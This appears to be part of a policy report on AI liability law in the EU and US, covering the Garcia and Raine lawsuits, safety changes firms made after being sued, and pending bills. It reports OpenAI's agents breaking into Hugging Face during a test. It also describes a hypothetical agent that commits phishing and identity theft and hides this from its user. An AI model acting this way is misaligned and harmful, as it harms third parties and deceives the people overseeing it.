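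The product liability directive already treats a defective AI product much like a defective charger, so Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds. Her point about testing is stronger. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The directive would give Hugging Face no claim, because it compensates only individuals. Even an individual harmed in such a test might have no claim, since the model might not yet be on the market or in commercial use in the EU. The directive therefore gives a lab less reason to prevent harm that a model causes before its release than harm it causes afterwards.

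The AI Act doesn't deal with compensation, so Kokalari's answer does not fill this gap. Fines can make a lab more careful, but only if regulators discover the problem and set the fine high enough. Not all centre-right members think the current rules work well. Uuk told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German member, had criticised the Act's enforcement and said that companies were doing too little to keep control of their models.

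Lawmakers have a better case for waiting before they change the rules for products already on sale. Courts have not yet ruled under the new directive, and their judgments may settle some of the doubts about online models and recourse. The Commission must also evaluate the directive, including its costs and the availability of insurance, by 9 December 2030. But courts cannot extend the directive to companies' losses, so lawmakers would learn little about that issue by waiting.

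## What American courts and bills do, and how AI firms have responded

The United States has no national counterpart to the European directive. Each state has its own injury law, which judges have mostly made case by case. Congress has debated bills on AI liability but has not passed any. An American patient who sued over the health chatbot would therefore rely on rules that courts developed for cars, drugs and machine parts.

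### The rule for component suppliers

Many state courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under its rule, a component supplier is liable if a defect in the component causes the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product and the integration caused the defect that did the harm. A firm that sells a sound component and stays out of the product's design is not liable. The same principle had helped DuPont win its trials over jaw implants.

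The kidney patient could argue that the lab's model is defective because it recommends doses without asking about other illnesses. The lab would answer that the model is sound for general use and that the health company chose to put it into a medical product without checking its answers. If the court agreed with the lab, the patient would have to show that the lab took a substantial part in building the chatbot. Sending engineers to help design it might be enough, though selling access on standard terms probably would not.

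The rule gives a lab a reason to remove faults that would appear in any product built on its model, but it also discourages the lab from working closely with customers. Suppose a customer's chatbot has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, and the lab could halve that chance by spending 1 to help test it. The help would prevent 5 of expected harm, but it might make the lab liable for half the damages when it would otherwise owe nothing. In that case, helping would cost the lab 3.5, which is the 1 it spends plus 2.5 in expected damages.

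A company that can pay its damages would cover that cost through a higher fee, because its expected damages would fall from 10 to 2.5. A company worth only 20 would not, because its expected damages would fall only from 2 to 1. If the two firms were jointly and severally liable, the lab would also have to pay what the company could not, so helping would cost the lab 5. The rule therefore discourages help most when the customer is small, which is probably when it needs help most. Courts could reduce this problem by not counting safety advice as taking a substantial part in the design.

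### Google as an alleged component maker

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested the component rule on a language model. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that runs the app, its two founders and Google. The founders had developed language models at Google before leaving to start the company in 2021. Google rehired them in 2024, in a deal that also gave it a licence to the company's technology.

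Garcia alleged that the app's underlying model originated at Google and that Google had supplied the computing infrastructure it needed. Google replied that it and the app's maker were separate companies, and that it had not designed or managed the app or any component of it.

In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas its characters expressed. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) had reported that courts more often refused to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one.

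Conway also found it plausible that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app, so the claim against Google as a component maker survived. A claim that Google had knowingly assisted the company's wrongdoing survived too. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and families in several other states, without disclosing the terms. No jury decided whether Google had supplied a component or whether the app was defective.

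Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that parties settle the vast majority of viable injury claims, which slows the development of the law. They add that the prospect of a long lawsuit can still change a company's behaviour.

For other labs, the case mainly shows the legal risk of close ties to start-ups. Google's alleged contribution went well beyond selling access to a model on standard terms, and a lab that does only that might still get a suit dismissed early. A cautious lab might respond by making its models safer for teenagers, or by investing in fewer start-ups and giving them less help. The ruling encourages both responses, but only the first clearly makes products safer.

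### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so most suits against it test how much care an AI firm owes its users, not how courts would divide liability between a developer and a deployer. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that its design was defective. Other families and users filed seven more suits on one day that November.

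OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If courts accepted the argument about terms of use, a firm could protect itself from liability simply by forbidding dangerous uses in those terms. It would then have less reason to make the product safe for people who ignore them, although it knows that some teenagers will.

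One suit does involve a second firm. In December 2025 the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. The estate alleged that Microsoft had approved the release of a ChatGPT model despite knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety tests short. Holding partners liable on those facts would give them a reason to insist on proper tests. It could also lead them to avoid safety reviews so that they can't be held liable for approving an unsafe model.

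More suits followed in 2026, including ones over a missed blood clot and an epilepsy medicine. Ramakrishnan says the courts have only started to decide the first large batch of such claims. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that in October 2026 there were still few precedents on who pays for damage by AI agents or how careful a developer has to be.

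### What the firms changed after being sued

Both Character.AI and OpenAI announced safety measures soon after families sued them.

| Date | Lawsuit | Safety change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces a pop-up that directs users to a suicide-prevention line, and model changes for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
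| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI publishes plans that include parental controls |
| September 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | | OpenAI says a model update has cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65–80% |
| October 2025 | | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages to protect minors |

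The changes closely match the complaints, which is some evidence that the lawsuits mattered, but the timing does not prove it. Character.AI and OpenAI each announced measures at almost the same time as a suit became public. A firm can hardly design a safety feature in a day, so they must already have been working on some of these measures, perhaps because they expected to be sued. OpenAI had also added break reminders to ChatGPT about three weeks before the Raines sued.

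Regulators and lawmakers were also increasing pressure on AI firms. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from seven companies about companion chatbots. California passed a law on these chatbots in October. Later that month, senators introduced a bill to ban them for minors, and Character.AI announced its own restriction the next day.

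Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers in August 2025 after an embarrassing Reuters investigation, although no family had brought a comparable suit against it over a teenager's death. Publicity can evidently produce similar changes without a lawsuit. To separate the effects of publicity and lawsuits, researchers would need data on many firms, some facing lawsuits and some not, as Galasso and Luo had for medical devices.

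American evidence law may have made it easier for the firms to act quickly. Federal courts generally do not let victims use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, though victims can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a disputed precaution was feasible. So a firm that fixes its chatbot during a lawsuit takes some legal risk, but less than if victims could use the fix as proof of a defect.

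All the changes in the table came from firms that ran the chatbot themselves. Age checks and parental controls are mostly the deployer's job, so these changes are weak evidence of what a lab would do if courts made it liable for a product that another company runs.

### Negligence with a malfunction rule

Lawyers disagree about whether ordinary negligence law gives labs enough reason to be careful. Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides this from the user. The user did nothing wrong, so the victims would have to sue the developer and identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft. Weil thinks they may be unable to identify one.

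Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule but add the malfunction doctrine from product liability law. Victims could take their case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless if the model did something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong, or if it clearly fell short of the safety that people may legitimately expect. Ramakrishnan would also let victims recover for some economic and emotional losses, which negligence law often excludes. That matters for the phishing victims, who lost money but were not physically injured.

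He prefers negligence partly because a court can consider benefits that the developer isn't paid for, such as a free model's value to researchers. Negligence also covers more situations than product liability, which may not apply when a lab uses a model internally or when thieves steal its weights. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers who are testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. The lab may have been negligent even though it sold nothing.

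Weil objects that courts will ask only whether the developer used well-established precautions. Suppose those precautions cost $4,000 a year in the single-firm example, where the best level of spending is $9,000. The developer would then stop at $4,000, even though spending another $5,000 on newer methods would prevent $10,000 of expected harm.

Under a malfunction doctrine, the result depends on juries. If they hold the developer liable in half of all malfunctions, however careful it was, the developer spends about $6,100 and the chance of injury is 1.4%. If they always excuse a developer that used established precautions, it goes back to spending $4,000. The doctrine therefore weakens Weil's objection but doesn't fully answer it.

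Congress could influence which safety practices count as established. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have the standards agency NIST publish guidance on securing AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Since courts use industry standards to judge negligence, the guidance would push careless labs to catch up but give the best labs little reason to go further.

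Like the European presumptions, a malfunction doctrine could give labs less reason to avoid testing their models, because a lab can use test results to defend itself. Still, Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage labs from investigating and disclosing new risks. He concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need to check labs' work in advance.

His proposal is about developers, so a health company would presumably remain under ordinary negligence. The kidney patient would then have to identify a mistake the company made, for example that nobody with medical training had checked the answers. The proposal would give the lab a reason to spend on safety without removing the company's existing one.

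### How the bills divide liability

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, members of Congress began proposing new rules on who should pay for such incidents. The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own.

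The table compares the main proposals with ordinary negligence law, under which both firms already have some reason to be careful.

| Proposal | Stage | Who gains a reason to spend | Who loses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, September 2025 | Developer | Some deployers |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate proposal, September 2026 | Developer; deployers that might be reckless | Nobody |
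| CLAIM Act | House draft, October 2026 | Developer | Probably nobody |
| Trump America AI Act | Senate discussion draft, March 2026 | Both | Nobody |
| Lummis's bill | Senate bill, 2025 | Professionals who use AI | Developer |
| Illinois SB 3444 | State bill, 2026 | Nobody | Developer |
| Rhode Island SB 358 | State bill, 2025 | Developer | Nobody |
| Model bill on catastrophic harm | Text for legislators, July 2026 | Developer | Deployer |

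### Bills that focus on the developer

The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. Victims could sue over a defective design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* compares the bill with traditional product liability law and notes that it draws partly on an older model act for ordinary products.

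Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer would be liable like a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes an exception for cases where the developer cannot pay or is beyond the court's reach. The deployer would then be liable in the developer's place and could seek reimbursement from it. If the developer is in court and solvent, the judge would have to dismiss a deployer that neither modified nor misused the system. If both firms contributed to the harm, they could be jointly and severally liable.

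This gives deployers a reason to choose developers that can pay, but little reason to test what they buy. State law could reduce this effect because the bill would override only state rules that conflict with it.

The health company might still be liable as a developer, because it designed the chatbot and the bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. Both the company and the lab would then have a reason to take care. The deployer's protection would mainly benefit a clinic that uses the finished chatbot.

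The bill would also void contract terms between developers and deployers that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. If courts applied this to a clause requiring the deployer to reimburse the developer, the developer would have to bear its own share of injury costs. The bill would apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, but this provision does less for safety because new liability cannot change how carefully a firm trained its old models.

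Hawley's newer proposal, with Democrat Chris Murphy, covers only hacking. As 葉 (2026) describes it in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, while an operator would be liable only for knowingly letting an agent cause damage recklessly. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims. On 1 October 2026, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) called the bill upcoming, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it.

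Suppose this bill were the only source of liability in the worked example, and a court required the developer to spend 3.64 but considered a deployer reckless only if it spent less than 1. If both firms spent just enough to comply, the chance of harm would be 10.8% and the total cost would be 15.4. If the court required 3.64 of each firm, the total cost would be 11.9. The more lenient test for deployers is therefore a weakness, though ordinary negligence law would partly make up for it where it applies.

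Criminal liability has an advantage when a firm cannot pay damages. Murphy said that executives could go to prison, and that threat remains even if the firm is bankrupt. But the threat of prosecution may also make employees more reluctant to write down what they know about a model's ability to hack.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

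This could work well if deployers remained liable for negligence. In the worked example, a deployer that owed only half the damages when careless would still spend the required 3.64, because spending less would cost it at least 5.6. The developer would then bear the whole loss and take the best care too, as under strict liability with a defence. This result requires the deployer to be able to pay at least a quarter of the harm.

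The Trump America AI Act would instead put a duty of care on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). This duty resembles the negligence rule for two firms, so its success would depend on courts setting the right standard of care for each.

### Bills that would shield developers

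Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill would protect developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided the developers disclose how their models work. NBC News reports that the protection would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. A doctor who could no longer share liability with the developer would have more reason to check the AI's advice, but the developer would have less reason to improve it. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, this trade-off is beneficial only while AI advice is unreliable enough to be worth checking.

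As introduced, the Illinois bill SB 3444 would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. A developer would qualify if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill. The bill's effect, like that of Kretschmer and colleagues' exemption for disclosure, depends on whether the reports have to describe effective safety work.

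Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls this kind of immunity a carrot, offered in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. The immunity is worth more to a lab that would otherwise face large liability. But neither bill would protect the public much if the remaining defendant were too poor to pay damages.

A federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum has a narrower exemption, under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Someone who uses a model to write a computer worm will rarely be able to pay for the damage, so the exemption would remove the only defendant with much money. It would also weaken developers' reason to build safeguards against misuse. Whether existing law makes developers liable for such misuse is uncertain. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect many courts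 to hear claims that a developer failed to guard against foreseeable misuse, but some courts have protected gun manufacturers from similar claims.

### Bills that would make developers strictly liable

Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped to design, addresses the phishing example. It would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be a legal wrong had a human done it, and neither the user nor a firm that had adapted the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. Victims would not have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take. Like other strict liability rules, this would give the developer a reason to take every worthwhile precaution.

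The foresight condition could create a gap in liability. Suppose a health company foresees that an agent might misbehave, takes every reasonable precaution, and the agent harms someone anyway. The company has not been negligent, but because it foresaw the danger, the developer may escape strict liability too. A better rule would release the developer only if the company had also failed to take reasonable care.

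The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model bill that would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without proof of a defect. Developers that contributed to the same model would be jointly and severally liable and would divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. A developer that released a model's weights would remain liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else modified the model. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to test the model before release, since it could do little to prevent harm afterwards.

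Deployers would be exempt, even those that create the danger themselves. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) covers ordinary product liability and could hold more firms liable. It would treat frontier models as products, and their developers as manufacturers unless a third party had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability along the supply chain. A developer of an open-weight model might welcome substantial changes by customers, because those changes could end its liability as a manufacturer.

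### Federal talks that could override state law

Senate leaders have also discussed a duty of care that regulators would enforce before anyone is hurt. It would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government examiners to test products. The duty would work like a safety floor on the developer, which cannot backfire in Laufer and colleagues' model.

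The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If it overrode state liability rules, developers could lose as much reason to spend on safety as they gained, especially for everyday injuries that a duty about catastrophes does not cover. As of September 2026, the proposal seemed unlikely to become law. *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (凤凰网科技, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that Trump considered the government's existing powers sufficient and had suggested he would not sign a bill with new AI rules.
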